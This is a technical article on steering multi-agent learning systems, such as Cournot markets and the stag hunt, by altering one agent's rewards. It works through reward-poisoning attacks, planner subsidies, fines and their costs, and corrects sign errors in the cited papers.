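# Steering a multi-agent system through one agent's incentives: benevolent planners and malicious attackers

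## Games, learning agents and the idea of steering

Steering a multi-agent system means changing the rewards or information of learning agents so that their joint behaviour settles on a chosen outcome. The agents may be firms deciding how much to produce, bidders in an online auction, or programs that trade or drive for their owners. The steerer is called a planner if it aims to raise social welfare, and an attacker if it aims at private gain or harm. Either can work through a single agent, called the steered agent. The steerer changes that agent's rewards, the agent changes its behaviour, and the other agents change theirs in response.

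Why this could work at all takes a little game theory and a little learning theory to explain.

### Equilibrium and welfare

A game consists of agents, a set of actions for each agent, and a utility for each agent. An agent's utility is a number, such as profit, that it tries to maximize and that depends on what every agent does. An agent's best response is the action that gives it the highest utility, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a joint choice of actions in which every agent plays a best response to the others, so no agent can gain by changing only its own action.

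An equilibrium in this sense need not be a good outcome. Judging whether it is requires a measure of social welfare, meaning how good an outcome is for a stated group. The usual measure is the sum of the members' utilities, which *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) uses as an example of what a game designer might want to increase. Selfish agents have no reason to increase this sum, because each considers only how its action affects its own utility. A group can therefore settle at an equilibrium that no member will leave alone, even though all of them would be better off if they changed their actions together.

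### A market with three firms

Cournot competition, a model of rival producers that Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838, shows this with very little arithmetic. Three firms make the same product. Each chooses how much to make, and the price falls as their total output X rises:

price = 10 − 0.05X

Each unit costs 1 to produce, and no firm can make more than 50. These numbers come from *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* (Yao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which simulates the same market with 10, 50 and 100 firms. The example here uses three firms so that it can be followed by hand.

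Let x be one firm's output and R the combined output of its two rivals. The firm's profit is

x · (10 − 0.05(x + R)) − x = 9x − 0.05x² − 0.05xR

and the slope of that profit, the gain from making slightly more, is 9 − 0.1x − 0.05R. Profit peaks where the slope is zero, which gives the best response

x = 90 − R/2

So the firm makes 90 units minus half of its rivals' total output. (If the rivals make fewer than 80 units in total, the formula gives more than the firm's capacity of 50, so it produces 50.) At an equilibrium, all three firms satisfy this equation. Subtracting one firm's equation from another's shows that the difference between their outputs equals half of itself, so it must be zero and all three produce the same amount. If that amount is x, then x = 90 − x, and each firm makes 45 units. Total output is 135, the price is 3.25, and each firm earns 45 × 2.25 = 101.25. A firm that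 alone changes its output to 40 or 50 earns 100, so none has a reason to change. With n firms, the same steps give 180/(n + 1) units each.

If all three firms cut back to 40, the price rises to 4 and each earns 120, which is better for all of them. But this arrangement is unstable, because a firm whose rivals both make 40 can earn 125 by making 50. The extra output lowers the price on everyone's units, and the firm counts only the loss on its own. The equilibrium is therefore a poor outcome for the firms. It is better for their customers, who pay 3.25 instead of 4, so any discussion of welfare has to specify whose utilities are added up.

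### How agents find an equilibrium

The derivation assumed that a firm knows the price formula and its rivals' output, but real firms often know much less. Under bandit feedback, an agent sees only the reward of the action it took. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with a Cournot market in *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Online Learning in Strongly Monotone Games with Bandit Feedback*. A firm observes the market price and can work out its own profit, but it doesn't see the other firms' production, so it can't calculate how its profit would change if it produced more.

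Even with better information, the equilibrium isn't easy to reach. Suppose each firm observes last round's outputs and plays its best response to them. If all three start at 40, each sees rivals making 80 and moves to 50. Next round each sees rivals making 100 and moves back to 40. They alternate like this forever and never settle at the equilibrium of 45. Working independently, Theocharis showed in 1960, as Villanova, Paradís and colleagues (2012) recount, that Cournot's equilibrium is stable with two sellers, oscillatory with three and unstable with more. The economist Tord Palander had already found that three firms can oscillate endlessly and that convergence fails with more than three. Others published corrections to Theocharis's work almost at once, and Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) are still studying the patterns in *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies*.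 Predicting behaviour from an equilibrium therefore also requires knowing how the agents learn.

The weakest standard that researchers usually set for a sensible learner concerns regret. After T rounds, an agent's regret is the gap between what the best single fixed action would have earned against the others' actual play and what the agent did earn:

Regret(T) = maxₓ Σₜ [uₜ(x) − uₜ(xₜ)]

Here uₜ is the agent's utility in round t as a function of its own action, and xₜ is the action it took. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than T, so its average regret per round shrinks to zero. An agent can achieve this without knowing the rules of the game or even that other agents exist.

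*Bandit Learning in Concave N-Person Games* (Bravo, Leslie and Mertikopoulos, 2018) studies learners of this kind that use only their own payoffs. In the three-firm market, where an action is a single number, the procedure works roughly as follows.

1. The firm keeps a base output, and each round it tosses a coin and produces slightly more or slightly less than that.
2. It multiplies the profit it receives by +1 or −1, according to the coin, and divides by the size of the deviation. The result is an estimate of the slope of its profit.
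3. It moves its base output a small step in the direction of the estimate. Over time both the steps and the deviations shrink.

Each estimate is very inaccurate on its own. Suppose a firm has a base output of 40, its rivals produce 90 in total, and it deviates by one unit. At 41 it earns 100.45, so it estimates a slope of +100.45. At 39 it earns 99.45 and estimates −99.45. The true slope is 0.5, which is also the average of the two estimates, so over many rounds the noise cancels and a slight pull toward higher output remains. Bravo and colleagues explain that trying two outputs in succession and comparing the profits fails in a game because the other agents have also moved by the second trial, so the firm is sampling a different profit function.

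Low regret alone doesn't make a group of agents settle down. The game itself must also have some property that leads them to do so. Bravo and colleagues cite work in which no-regret learners cycle forever, even in two-player zero-sum games where both players have full information. In other examples, the play is chaotic.

### Rosen's condition

The usual candidate comes from Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*. Suppose that each agent's utility is concave in its own action, which means that doing more brings diminishing returns. Let vᵢ(x) be the slope of agent i's utility in its own action when the joint choice is x. Rosen's condition holds if there are positive weights λᵢ such that, for any two different joint choices x and x′,

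Σᵢ λᵢ · (vᵢ(x′) − vᵢ(x)) · (x′ᵢ − xᵢ) < 0

(When an action has several components, the product is an inner product.) In words, whenever the agents move from one joint choice to another, their incentives shift, on balance, against the direction of the move. Agents that have raised their output tend to find a further increase less attractive, and those that have cut back tend to find an increase more attractive.

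A game that meets the condition has exactly one equilibrium. Suppose there were two, x and y. At x no agent gains by moving toward its action in y, so vᵢ(x) · (yᵢ − xᵢ) is zero or negative for every agent. At y no agent gains by moving back, so vᵢ(y) · (yᵢ − xᵢ) is zero or positive. If we subtract the first quantity from the second and add up the differences over the agents with their weights, the sum can't be negative, which contradicts the condition.

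In a strongly monotone game the bound is stricter. In place of zero, the right-hand side is −β‖x′ − x‖², where β is a positive constant and ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two joint choices, so incentives push back harder the further the agents have moved. The three-firm market qualifies. If the firms change their outputs by d₁, d₂ and d₃, the left-hand side with equal weights comes to

−0.05 · [(d₁ + d₂ + d₃)² + d₁² + d₂² + d₃²]

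which is never above −0.05 times the squared distance. Hence β = 0.05, the slope of the price line, and this matches the general result of Lin and colleagues. Yao and colleagues print a value twice as large, apparently a slip: if one firm adds a unit and another drops one, the first square vanishes and the left-hand side is exactly −0.05 times the squared distance.

Bravo and colleagues proved that in games that meet Rosen's condition, if all agents follow the kind of rule they studied, the agents' actual actions converge to the equilibrium with probability 1. This is a stronger result than convergence of the long-run average, and it is the one that matters to anyone whose income depends on today's price. Convergence is slow. For strongly monotone games, they showed that the expected squared distance from equilibrium after T rounds falls at least as fast as T^(−1/3), so cutting it tenfold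 may take a thousand times as many rounds. Lin and colleagues improved the rate to T^(−1/2), which reduces that to a hundred times as many rounds. Apart from logarithmic factors, no method that relies on bandit feedback can beat this rate. *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback* (2024) extends convergence to monotone games in general, at a rate of T^(−1/4).

It is unclear how many real situations fit. Lin and colleagues list auctions that divide a resource in proportion to the bids, and price competition among retailers when each retailer's price affects its own demand more than all the other prices combined. These examples are reasonable but simplified. The convergence theorems also assume that every agent runs a suitable learning rule, so they do not cover a market in which one firm plans ahead and exploits the others' learning.

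### Where the question comes from

Strongly monotone games are attractive to a steerer because learning agents converge to the equilibrium implied by the rewards they observe. If the steerer falsifies or supplements one agent's rewards, and the altered game is still strongly monotone, the whole group converges to the altered game's equilibrium.

Yao and colleagues proved that an attacker who corrupts the utility observations of a single agent can lead the group away from its equilibrium with a sublinear budget, meaning one that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Earlier work had mostly dealt with attacks on a lone learner or on many agents at once, and they argued that one vulnerable agent, or one insider, is a more realistic target. Their motivating examples are trading algorithms and communicating vehicles. In closing, among the limitations and open problems, they remark that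 a benevolent planner could use the same vulnerability to guide a system toward a better outcome by giving incentives to one agent. They call this "steering for social good" but do not develop the idea.

The gap is larger than the remark suggests. In Yao and colleagues' main theorem, steering succeeds if the new equilibrium lies at least a certain distance from the old one. That is a natural goal for a saboteur, since almost any displacement will do. A planner needs the displacement to go in a useful direction, and welfare doesn't appear in the theorem. Yao and colleagues do offer an approximate formula for the direction, which gives a planner a starting point.

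Research on planners usually lets them influence more than one agent's incentives. Thoma and colleagues describe the general task as choosing the rules or payoffs of a game so that its equilibrium serves the designer's aim, and they mention interacting AI agents as a coming application. Their designer can adjust every player's payoffs. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026, first circulated in 2023) studies a mediator who watches no-regret learners and may pay any of them. Zhang, Farina and colleagues point out that the problem is trivial with unlimited money, because the mediator can buy any behaviour it likes. The problem becomes interesting when the budget is tight, and restricting the mediator to one agent adds a different constraint.

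### Two ways for one agent to matter

The three-firm market has only one equilibrium, so a steerer can't choose among several but can shift the existing one. If a change in rewards leads the first firm to produce less than 90 − R/2 at every level of its rivals' output, the other two respond by producing more, the first firm adjusts, and the three settle at a new joint choice that was not an equilibrium of the original game. A small enough change in rewards produces a small shift.

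Other games have several equilibria, and one agent can move the group from one to another. The textbook case is the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare. A hunter who chooses hare gets 2 whatever the other does. Catching a stag takes both hunters and is worth 3 to each, while a hunter who tries it alone gets 0. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, but the second is worse for both hunters. Stag is the better choice only if the other hunter will choose it with a probability above two thirds, so two learners who both start with a lower estimate end up hunting hare. Zhang and colleagues plot the paths of learners in a variant of this game from four starting points, and three of the four lead to the worse equilibrium.

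Now suppose someone pays one hunter slightly more than 2 for every day she hunts stag. Stag becomes her best choice whatever her partner does. Her unpaid partner learns that stag now brings him 3 and switches to it too, so paying one of the two hunters is enough to get both to hunt stag. Zhang and colleagues let their mediator pay every player, so their theorems don't settle how far this applies to larger groups.

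The two effects differ most once the steerer stops. The hunters keep hunting stag without pay, since neither gains by going back to hare alone. The three firms, facing their true profits again, gradually return to 45 units each, although this may take a long time if their learning steps have become small.

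## How a change in one agent's rewards moves the whole equilibrium

The method that Yao and colleagues use to move a group of learners is a utility shift. The steerer picks one agent, k, and replaces its utility by a copy slid sideways by an amount δ:

ũₖ(xₖ, x₋ₖ) = uₖ(xₖ + δ, x₋ₖ) + Δ(x₋ₖ)

Here xₖ is agent k's action, x₋ₖ is everyone else's actions, and Δ is an offset that keeps the cost of steering low. The offset depends only on the others' actions, so it doesn't change which action is best for agent k. The method works as follows.

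1. Before the game starts, the steerer chooses the agent and the size of the shift, and works out the altered utility.
2. In each round the agents act as usual. The steerer sees their actions and adds the difference ũₖ − uₖ to the reward that agent k observes. All the other agents observe their true rewards.
3. Every agent goes on learning. Agent k learns from altered rewards, so the group behaves as if it were playing the altered game and converges to that game's equilibrium.

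The steerer never touches anyone's actions, not even agent k's.

A positive δ lowers the best response. If agent k's true utility peaks at 45, the copy with δ = 2 peaks at 43, because 43 + 2 = 45. It is easier to work with s = −δ, the amount by which the best response rises.

In the three-firm market, each firm makes 45 units. Suppose s = 2 for firm 1. When its rivals make 90 units between them, firm 1 actually earns 101.25 from 45 units and 101.05 from 47. In the shifted copy, ignoring the offset, it earns 101.05 from 45 units and 101.25 from 47, so 47 units pay best. Firm 1's best response therefore changes from 90 − R/2 to 92 − R/2, where R is its rivals' combined output.

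When firm 1 makes 47 units, each rival's best response to the other two firms' outputs is 44⅓. Firm 1 then faces less competition, so its best response rises to 47⅔. The rivals drop to about 44.1, and firm 1 rises to about 47.9. Each step is a third the size of the one before, and the outputs approach 48 for firm 1 and 44 for each rival. Real learners all adjust at once and from noisy estimates, but they settle at the same point because it is the only one where all three firms are making their best responses: 92 − 88/2 = 48 for firm 1, and 90 − 92/2 = 44 for each rival.

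A shift of 2 raises firm 1's output by 3, because firm 1 adds an extra unit in response to its rivals' cuts. The rivals cut their combined output by 2, so total output rises only from 135 to 136.

### When the altered game still has one equilibrium

A steerer could apply the same construction in any game with continuous utilities. Yao and colleagues can guarantee that the group settles at a new equilibrium only when the original game is strongly monotone, the steered agent's utility is smooth in a particular sense, and the shift is small enough.

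Strong monotonicity, with constant β, gives the original game a single equilibrium. It also limits how sharply best responses change with other agents' actions, which the proof needs to show that the equilibrium moves by some minimum distance. The agents can use different learning rules, but those rules must bring them to equilibrium in both the original and altered games.

The smoothness condition concerns what sliding does to the slope of agent k's utility. Let vₖ be that slope, and let

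h(x) = [vₖ(xₖ + δ, x₋ₖ) − vₖ(xₖ, x₋ₖ)] / |δ|

be the change in slope per unit of shift. The condition requires that h itself changes by at most L times the distance when the agents move from one joint choice to another. If h were the same everywhere, the shift would add a constant to agent k's incentive and leave the way incentives respond to movement untouched. If h varies, the shift also bends the incentives, and it could bend them enough to destroy the property that makes learners converge.

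The bound on the shift rules this out. In the original game, the sum that defines strong monotonicity is at most −β‖x′ − x‖². Sliding agent k's utility changes the sum by at most L|δ| · ‖x′ − x‖². In the altered game it is therefore at most

−(β − L|δ|) · ‖x′ − x‖²

which is still a strongly monotone bound as long as |δ| < β/L. Beyond that limit the altered game may happen to behave well, but it may also have several equilibria or learners that never settle, and the theorem is silent.

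The limit never matters in the Cournot market. A firm's slope is 9 − 0.1x − 0.05R, which is linear, so shifting it adds the same constant everywhere. L is therefore zero, and the game stays strongly monotone under any shift.

The guarantee allows smaller shifts in a Tullock contest, where agents put in effort to win a prize and each agent's chance of winning is its effort divided by the sum of everyone's effort and a constant a. Suppose that efforts range from 0 to 1, a is 1, and an effort of x costs x²/2. By the formulas that Yao and colleagues give for β and L, a steerer who wants to stay within the guarantee can then shift one contestant's best response by at most about 0.046 with 4 contestants and about 0.01 with 100.

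### The direction and size of the move

The displacement follows from the first-order conditions, which require each agent's slope to be zero at an equilibrium away from the limits on actions. At the old equilibrium x\*, every slope vᵢ(x\*) is zero. At the new equilibrium x̃, the unsteered agents' slopes are again zero, and so is agent k's altered slope, which means that vₖ(x̃ₖ − s, x̃₋ₖ) = 0.

Now write d for the displacement x̃ − x\*. The game Hessian H is a table whose entry in row i and column j measures how agent i's slope changes when agent j raises its action. To a first approximation, a move by d changes the slopes by Hd. For every agent except k, that change must be zero. For agent k it must equal uₖ″ · s, where uₖ″ is the second derivative of its utility in its own action, because the altered slope is measured s units further back. Solving for d gives

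d ≈ (k-th column of H⁻¹) · uₖ″ · s

With three firms, H has −0.1 on the diagonal and −0.05 everywhere else. The first column of its inverse is (−15, 5, 5), and a firm's own second derivative is −0.1. With s = 2 the formula gives

(−15, 5, 5) · (−0.1) · 2 = (3, −1, −1)

which is exactly the move from 45, 45, 45 to 48, 44, 44. It is exact because the profits are quadratic. In other games the error grows roughly with the square of the displacement, so the formula is reliable only for small shifts.

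Yao and colleagues print the same formula with δ in place of s. Under their definition, a positive δ lowers the steered agent's best response, so the printed formula has the wrong sign. The error comes from a missing minus sign in the derivative of the best responses. It doesn't affect their results about distance, but a planner who followed the printed formula would push the system in the wrong direction.

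Parise and Ozdaglar (2017) treat the problem more generally in *A variational inequality framework for network games*. In a network game, an agent's utility depends on its own action and on a weighted sum of its neighbours' actions. They give conditions under which the equilibrium changes smoothly with the game's parameters, and derive an explicit formula for its sensitivity, including for agents whose actions are constrained. Their framework covers games of strategic substitutes, such as the Cournot market, where an agent does less when others do more, and games of strategic complements, where an agent does more when others do.

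The effect of steering one agent depends heavily on the type of game. Suppose three agents have complementary actions, and each agent's best response rises by 0.25 for every unit the other two add. If a steerer raises the first agent's best response by 2, the first agent's action rises by 2.4 in equilibrium and the others' by 0.8 each. The total rises by 4, compared with 1 in the three-firm market, because the other agents raise their actions in response, while the other firms cut their output.

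As for distance, the main theorem of Yao and colleagues guarantees a displacement of at least

β · |δ| / ρ

where ρ is the largest spectral norm of H between the old and new equilibria. (The spectral norm is the greatest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector.) In the three-firm market β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.2, so a shift of 2 guarantees a displacement of at least 0.5. The actual distance is √(3² + 1² + 1²), or about 3.3.

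The guarantee is this loose because it also covers shifts applied to several agents at once, including shifts that the agents' reactions largely cancel. If a steerer raises all three firms' best responses by 2 units, each firm's expansion discourages the other two, and all three end up only 1 unit higher. Steering a single firm mostly avoids this cancellation.

A standard result also puts a ceiling on how far the equilibrium moves. *Existence and Uniqueness Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium* (2025) gives a version in which the equilibrium of a strongly monotone game moves by at most 1/β times the change in the agents' slopes at the old equilibrium. A shift of 2 changes firm 1's slope by 0.2, so the ceiling is 0.2/0.05 = 4. The true displacement is much closer to the ceiling than to the floor.

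The proof of the lower bound also has a gap, because it treats best responses as if actions had no limits. With three firms and δ = 400, the bound would guarantee a displacement of at least 100, but every output is between 0 and 50, so no two joint choices in the market are more than 87 apart. Once the steered agent reaches the end of its range, a larger shift has no further effect. The upper bound holds with or without such limits.

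### Ten, fifty and a hundred firms

These limits matter for the experiment. Yao and colleagues simulated markets of 10, 50 and 100 firms with the same price formula, costs and capacity as in the three-firm example. All the firms learned with the algorithm of Lin and colleagues and saw only their own profits. The steerer altered only firm 1's observed profit, with δ = 10. Each simulation ran 20 times, for about 17,500 rounds.

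Without steering, the firms approached the equilibrium of 180/(n + 1) units each. With steering, their distance from that equilibrium levelled off, as expected if they were converging to a different point. The remaining distance was smaller in larger markets. Yao and colleagues say this agrees with their theory, in which the guaranteed minimum for the Cournot market falls in proportion to 1/(n + 1).

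But a falling minimum doesn't imply a falling displacement, and in this market the displacement can be calculated exactly. Away from the limits on output, the formula gives

- a change of 2s · n/(n + 1) for the steered firm
- a change of −2s/(n + 1) for each of the others

so the steered firm's own move approaches 2s as the market grows. The overall distance rises slightly with n and approaches 2s too.

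It falls because output can't be negative. With δ = 10, the steered firm's best response drops by 10. In the ten-firm market, the firm's output starts at 16.4 units, and the formula would reduce it by 18.2, to −1.8, but it stops at zero. In the larger markets, output starts at 3.5 or 1.8 units, so it can fall by only that much. Lin and colleagues' algorithm keeps each trial within the allowed range by scaling its deviation with a barrier function that grows without bound near the ends of that range.

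The table gives the distances derived from the model for a downward shift (δ = 10) and an upward shift of the same size (δ = −10), which keeps every firm within its limits.

| Firms | Equilibrium output per firm | Guaranteed minimum | Distance with δ = 10 | Distance with δ = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.4 | 0.91 | 17.1 | 19.0 |
| 50 | 3.5 | 0.20 | 3.6 | 19.8 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.10 | 1.8 | 19.9 |

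With δ = 10, the steerer has in effect removed one firm from the market, and the distance mostly reflects how much that firm was producing. The remaining firms settle at 180/n units each, which is an increase from 16.4 to 18 in the ten-firm market and from 1.78 to 1.80 in the hundred-firm market. We can learn little from this result about whether a single agent's influence fades in a large group, because the shift was too large for the steered firm to respond to fully.

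An appendix describes what looks like the same experiment but gives δ as −10, while also reporting that the displacement shrinks as the market grows. By the definition of the shift, δ = −10 raises the steered firm's output, no firm reaches a limit, and the displacement should stay between 19 and 20. A further experiment with unequal costs and δ = −15 has the same problem. If δ was actually 10, that would explain the reported fall, but a misprinted sign doesn't resolve the conflict, because the appendix also reports lower social welfare under steering in the ten-firm market. If welfare there means total profit, that result fits an upward shift rather than a downward one.

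Yao and colleagues repeated the test with an older learning algorithm by Bravo and colleagues, again with δ = 10. The group again settled away from its original equilibrium, but they found no clear trend with the number of firms. They suggest that their lower bound may not be tight. The table supports this, since even with the limit at zero, the distance in the hundred-firm market is about 18 times the guaranteed minimum.

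### One agent against many

Steering one firm does affect the others less in a larger market. With a shift of 10 that stays within the limits, each unsteered firm moves by 1.8 units in a market of ten and by 0.2 in a market of a hundred, and total output changes by the same amounts. In a large market, most of the distance is the steered firm's own movement, so distance alone would mislead a steerer who cares about the group's behaviour.

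Steering a single agent also limits the directions in which the equilibrium can move. When an action is a single number, the steerer has only one number to choose. In the three-firm market, steering firm 1 can only move the three outputs forward or back along the line (3, −1, −1), until some firm reaches a limit. Steering a different firm moves them along a different line, but the steerer can't set all three outputs independently by steering only one firm.

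Yao and colleagues show that steering every agent removes this restriction in the Cournot market. To move the group by any displacement v, the steerer solves the earlier equation in reverse. For n firms, the required shift in firm i's best response is

sᵢ = (vᵢ + total of all the vⱼ) / 2

For example, to raise firm 1 from 45 to 48 while holding its two rivals at 45, the steerer must raise firm 1's best response by 3 and each rival's by 1.5. The increases of 1.5 offset the cuts the rivals would otherwise make.

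They add that steering many agents increases the displacement from the order of 1/n to a size that doesn't shrink with n. This is correct for the displacement they can guarantee, but it overstates the difference in actual distance, since steering one firm already produces a distance close to 2s if no limit gets in the way. The advantage of steering every firm is that the majority, which one-firm steering leaves unsteered, also moves by an amount that doesn't shrink with n. For example, if the number of firms is even and the steerer raises half of the best responses by s and lowers the other half by s, every firm moves by 2s, regardless of n.

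Moving everyone in the same direction remains hard. By the formula above, raising each firm's output by 1 unit takes a shift of 2 per firm in a market of three and 50.5 per firm in a market of a hundred, because each shift must also offset the firm's tendency to produce less when the others produce more.

Suppose a steerer wants the three firms to make 120 units in total instead of 135. Lowering every firm's best response by 10 achieves this, with each firm making 40 units. Lowering only firm 1's best response by 20 also works. The rivals expand until they each reach their capacity of 50, and firm 1 makes 90 − 20 − 50 = 20. Steering one firm is enough to reach the target total here, but the steerer can't choose how the output is divided among the firms.

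*Learning to Control Unknown Strongly Monotone Games* (Chandak, Bistritz and Bambos, 2024) studies targets of this kind. Its manager influences all the agents by adding a charge or bonus proportional to each agent's action. In the Cournot market, this changes behaviour in the same way as a utility shift, because shifting a quadratic profit curve by s changes its slope by a constant 0.1s. The shift of 2 for firm 1 corresponds to a bonus of 0.2 per unit, and lowering all three best responses by 10 corresponds to a charge of 1 per unit. A proportional charge preserves strong monotonicity in any game, so the manager faces no limit like β/L.

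The manager in this scheme sets a linear target, such as a total output of 120, and observes only how far the group is from it, not the agents' utilities or individual actions. It raises the charge while output is above the target and lowers it while output is below, rather than calculating the charge in advance. It adjusts the charge more slowly than the agents learn, so they stay close to the equilibrium for the current charge. Chandak and colleagues prove that the group then reaches the target with probability 1, provided that some joint choice meets the target with no agent at any of its limits. They also prove that the expected squared error falls at a rate close to t^(−1/4) after t rounds.

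In one simulation, 1,000 electricity customers each decided how much power to use in each of 24 hours. The manager adjusted 24 hourly charges, the same for every customer, until consumption in each hour matched its target. Without the charges, customers used too much in some hours and too little in others.

The proof assumes that the agents get unbiased but possibly noisy estimates of their own slopes. Chandak and colleagues note that estimates made from bandit feedback don't satisfy this assumption, so the result doesn't carry over directly to firms that see only their profits. The proof also assumes that the manager can charge everyone.

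## What steering costs: hidden penalties, open fines and payments

In Yao and colleagues' construction, the offset Δ keeps the steerer's spending from growing in proportion to the number of rounds, even though the steerer alters one agent's observed reward in every round.

### A false report that is true at rest

Let BRₖ be agent k's true best response to what the others are doing, and let s be the amount by which the steerer raises it. The offset is

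Δ(x₋ₖ) = uₖ(BRₖ + s, x₋ₖ) − uₖ(BRₖ, x₋ₖ)

Shifting the utility by s moves its peak from BRₖ to BRₖ + s but keeps the peak's height, which is more than agent k actually earns at BRₖ + s. The offset subtracts exactly this excess. The reported reward at the false best response therefore equals the true reward, so the steerer has nothing to add or subtract there.

In the three-firm market with s = 2, firm 1 settles at 48 units and its two rivals at 44 each. Firm 1's true best response to its rivals' total of 88 is 46. The table compares what firm 1 would earn at four output levels with what the steerer would report.

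| Firm 1's output | True profit | Reported profit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 105.6 | 104.8 | −0.8 |
| 46 | 105.8 | 105.4 | −0.4 |
| 48 | 105.6 | 105.6 | 0 |
| 50 | 105.0 | 105.4 | +0.4 |

The steerer misreports firm 1's profit by 0.2 for every unit between its output and 48. While firm 1 makes 48 units, its reported and real profits are both 105.6, so its accounts balance. It could earn 0.2 more by making 46 units, but whenever it tries this, the steerer reports 105.4 and the firm concludes that the move was a mistake. Without the offset, the steerer would have to report 105.8 at 48 units, overstating the profit by 0.2 in every round.

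### How quickly the spending falls

What the steerer spends depends on how fast the agents learn, because it only misreports while they are away from the new equilibrium. Suppose that after t rounds the expected p-th power of their distance from equilibrium is at most a constant times t^(−pα). A larger α means faster learning. Yao and colleagues prove that the expected total of all the misreports over T rounds is then at most a constant times

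T^(1 − pα/(p+1))

At its best setting, the algorithm in Yao and colleagues' main simulations is about as fast as bandit feedback allows. It has p = 2 and α = 1/4, which gives a budget bound of T^(5/6). For the older algorithm of Bravo and colleagues, α = 1/6 and the bound is T^(8/9). Both budgets are sublinear, but only slightly. At T^(5/6), average spending per round falls as T^(−1/6), so cutting it tenfold takes a million times as many rounds.

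The true cost is probably lower. The proof splits the rounds into likely ones, where the agents are close to equilibrium and the misreport is small, and unlikely ones, where it assumes the largest possible misreport. This is too pessimistic, since the misreport never exceeds a constant times the agents' distance from the new equilibrium. The expected misreport therefore falls at least as fast as the expected distance, which for the fastest algorithm is t^(−1/4). This adds up to T^(3/4) over T rounds, so cutting the average per round tenfold takes ten thousand times as many rounds.

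Yao and colleagues report the spending in their simulated markets only as plotted curves. In every setting, total spending grew more and more slowly, and it was lowest when the agents learned fastest. Still, with ten firms and the slowest of three learning rates, the total reached roughly 400,000 in about 17,500 rounds. This averages more than 20 per round, in a market where each firm earns 13.4 at the original equilibrium.

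The spending doesn't vanish if the steerer pushes an agent against a limit. If δ was 10 in these simulations, as the main text states, firm 1's false best response in the ten-firm market is −1 unit. The firm's output stops at zero, where the formula still gives a profit that is off by 1 in every round. In the hundred-firm market, the profit is off by 9.1 in every round. A steerer could fix this by calculating the offset from the output that the firm can reach.

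This budget measures how far the steerer falsifies the reports. A steerer who only tampers with what firm 1 observes pays no money to anyone. For an attacker, the budget roughly measures how much tampering there is to notice. A planner who works openly has to use real money, and the amounts are different.

### The same shift in the open

Suppose a planner wants firm 1 to make 48 units, may not deceive it, and can pay it but not charge it. If the three firms settle at 48, 44 and 44 units, firm 1 earns 105.6 per round from the market. It could earn 105.8 by always making 46 units, plus anything the planner pays for that output. A no-regret learner does at least as well in the long run as it would with any fixed action, so the planner must pay firm 1 at least 0.2 per round on average, indefinitely, however it designs the payments.

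Real subsidies cost more than this minimum. A prize of just over 0.2 for making exactly 48 units would be enough for a firm that compared all its options, but a firm that learns by small trial steps from 45 might never discover it. A bonus of 0.2 for each unit above 45 leads such a firm to 48 and costs 0.6 per round. The simplest scheme, a bonus of 0.2 on every unit, costs 9.6.

If the planner can also punish, steering costs it nothing once the market settles. Suppose it fines firm 1 0.2 for each unit by which its output falls short of 48. Starting from 45, firm 1 raises its output, its rivals cut theirs, and the market settles at the same 48, 44 and 44. Firm 1 then pays no fine, and the planner pays no subsidy. Below 48 units, the fine gives firm 1 the same incentive as the bonus on every unit, because either scheme makes each extra unit worth 0.2 more to it. The only difference is that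 firm 1 receives 9.6 more per round under the bonus.

A flat fine also works if it is large enough. When its rivals produce 45 units each, firm 1 would lose 0.45 in profit by moving from 45 units to 48, so the fine must exceed 0.45 at first. Once the rivals have cut back, a fine above 0.2 is enough to keep firm 1 at 48.

The 0.2 doesn't disappear under any of these schemes. It is the gap between firm 1's profit at the target and the most it could earn there, and someone has to bear it:

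- Under a subsidy, the planner pays it.
- Under a fine, firm 1 forgoes it knowingly, because the alternative is worse.
- Under a false report, firm 1 forgoes it without knowing.

A lasting shift therefore costs the steerer little only if it can deceive or punish the steered agent. To punish firm 1, the planner has to observe its output and have the authority to collect the fine, and firm 1 must believe the threat and be unable to escape it by leaving the market. In this example firm 1 has little reason to leave, since it earns 105.6 instead of the original 101.25. A planner that uses a subsidy still has to pay 0.2 despite that gain, because a learner compares its reward with what other actions would earn now, not with what it earned before the steering began.

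The gap grows with the square of the shift, s. In the Cournot market it is 0.05s², so a shift of 1 needs a permanent subsidy of at least 0.05 and a shift of 4 needs at least 0.8. This affects how many agents a planner should pay. To cut total output from 135 to 120, the planner can lower all three firms' best responses by 10, or firm 1's alone by 20. The second option leaves firm 1 at 20 units and each rival at its capacity of 50. Firm 1 could then earn 20 more by making 40 units, so paying it alone costs at least 20 per round. Paying all three costs at least 5 each, or 15 in total. A planner who can charge the firms 1 per unit, as the manager in Chandak and colleagues' paper could, reaches the same output and collects 120 per round.

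### Promises that cost nothing when everyone keeps to the plan

A planner that can only make payments is better off when its target is already an equilibrium of the original game. The steered agents then have nothing to gain by leaving the target, so the planner doesn't need to pay them to stay, though it still has to get them there.

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004) developed the basic method, called k-implementation, as Zhang and colleagues recount. An outside party promises non-negative payments that depend on what the players do, with the aim of making each player's target action weakly dominant, meaning at least as good as any other action whatever the other players do. The amount the outside party pays when all the players comply is k. Monderer and Tennenholtz observed that k can be zero only if the target actions form a Nash equilibrium.

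If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and each player has one definite target action, it is enough to promise each player who takes its target action a payment of 1 if at least one other player doesn't, and nothing otherwise. When all the others comply, complying is a best response because the target is an equilibrium. When someone else doesn't comply, the payment alone is worth at least as much as any utility the player could get by deviating. If everyone complies, no one is paid.

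In the stag hunt, the planner promises to pay each hunter 2, the value of a hare, whenever she hunts stag and her partner doesn't. Hunting stag now brings her at least 2 whatever her partner does, so it is never worse than hunting hare. If both hunters reason this way, they hunt stag together and the planner pays nothing.

Learners may not reason this way. If both hunters start with hare, a hunter who switched to stag would get the promised 2, which is no more than he already earns. Neither hunter has any regret, so both may keep hunting hare forever.

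### Steering learners with vanishing payments

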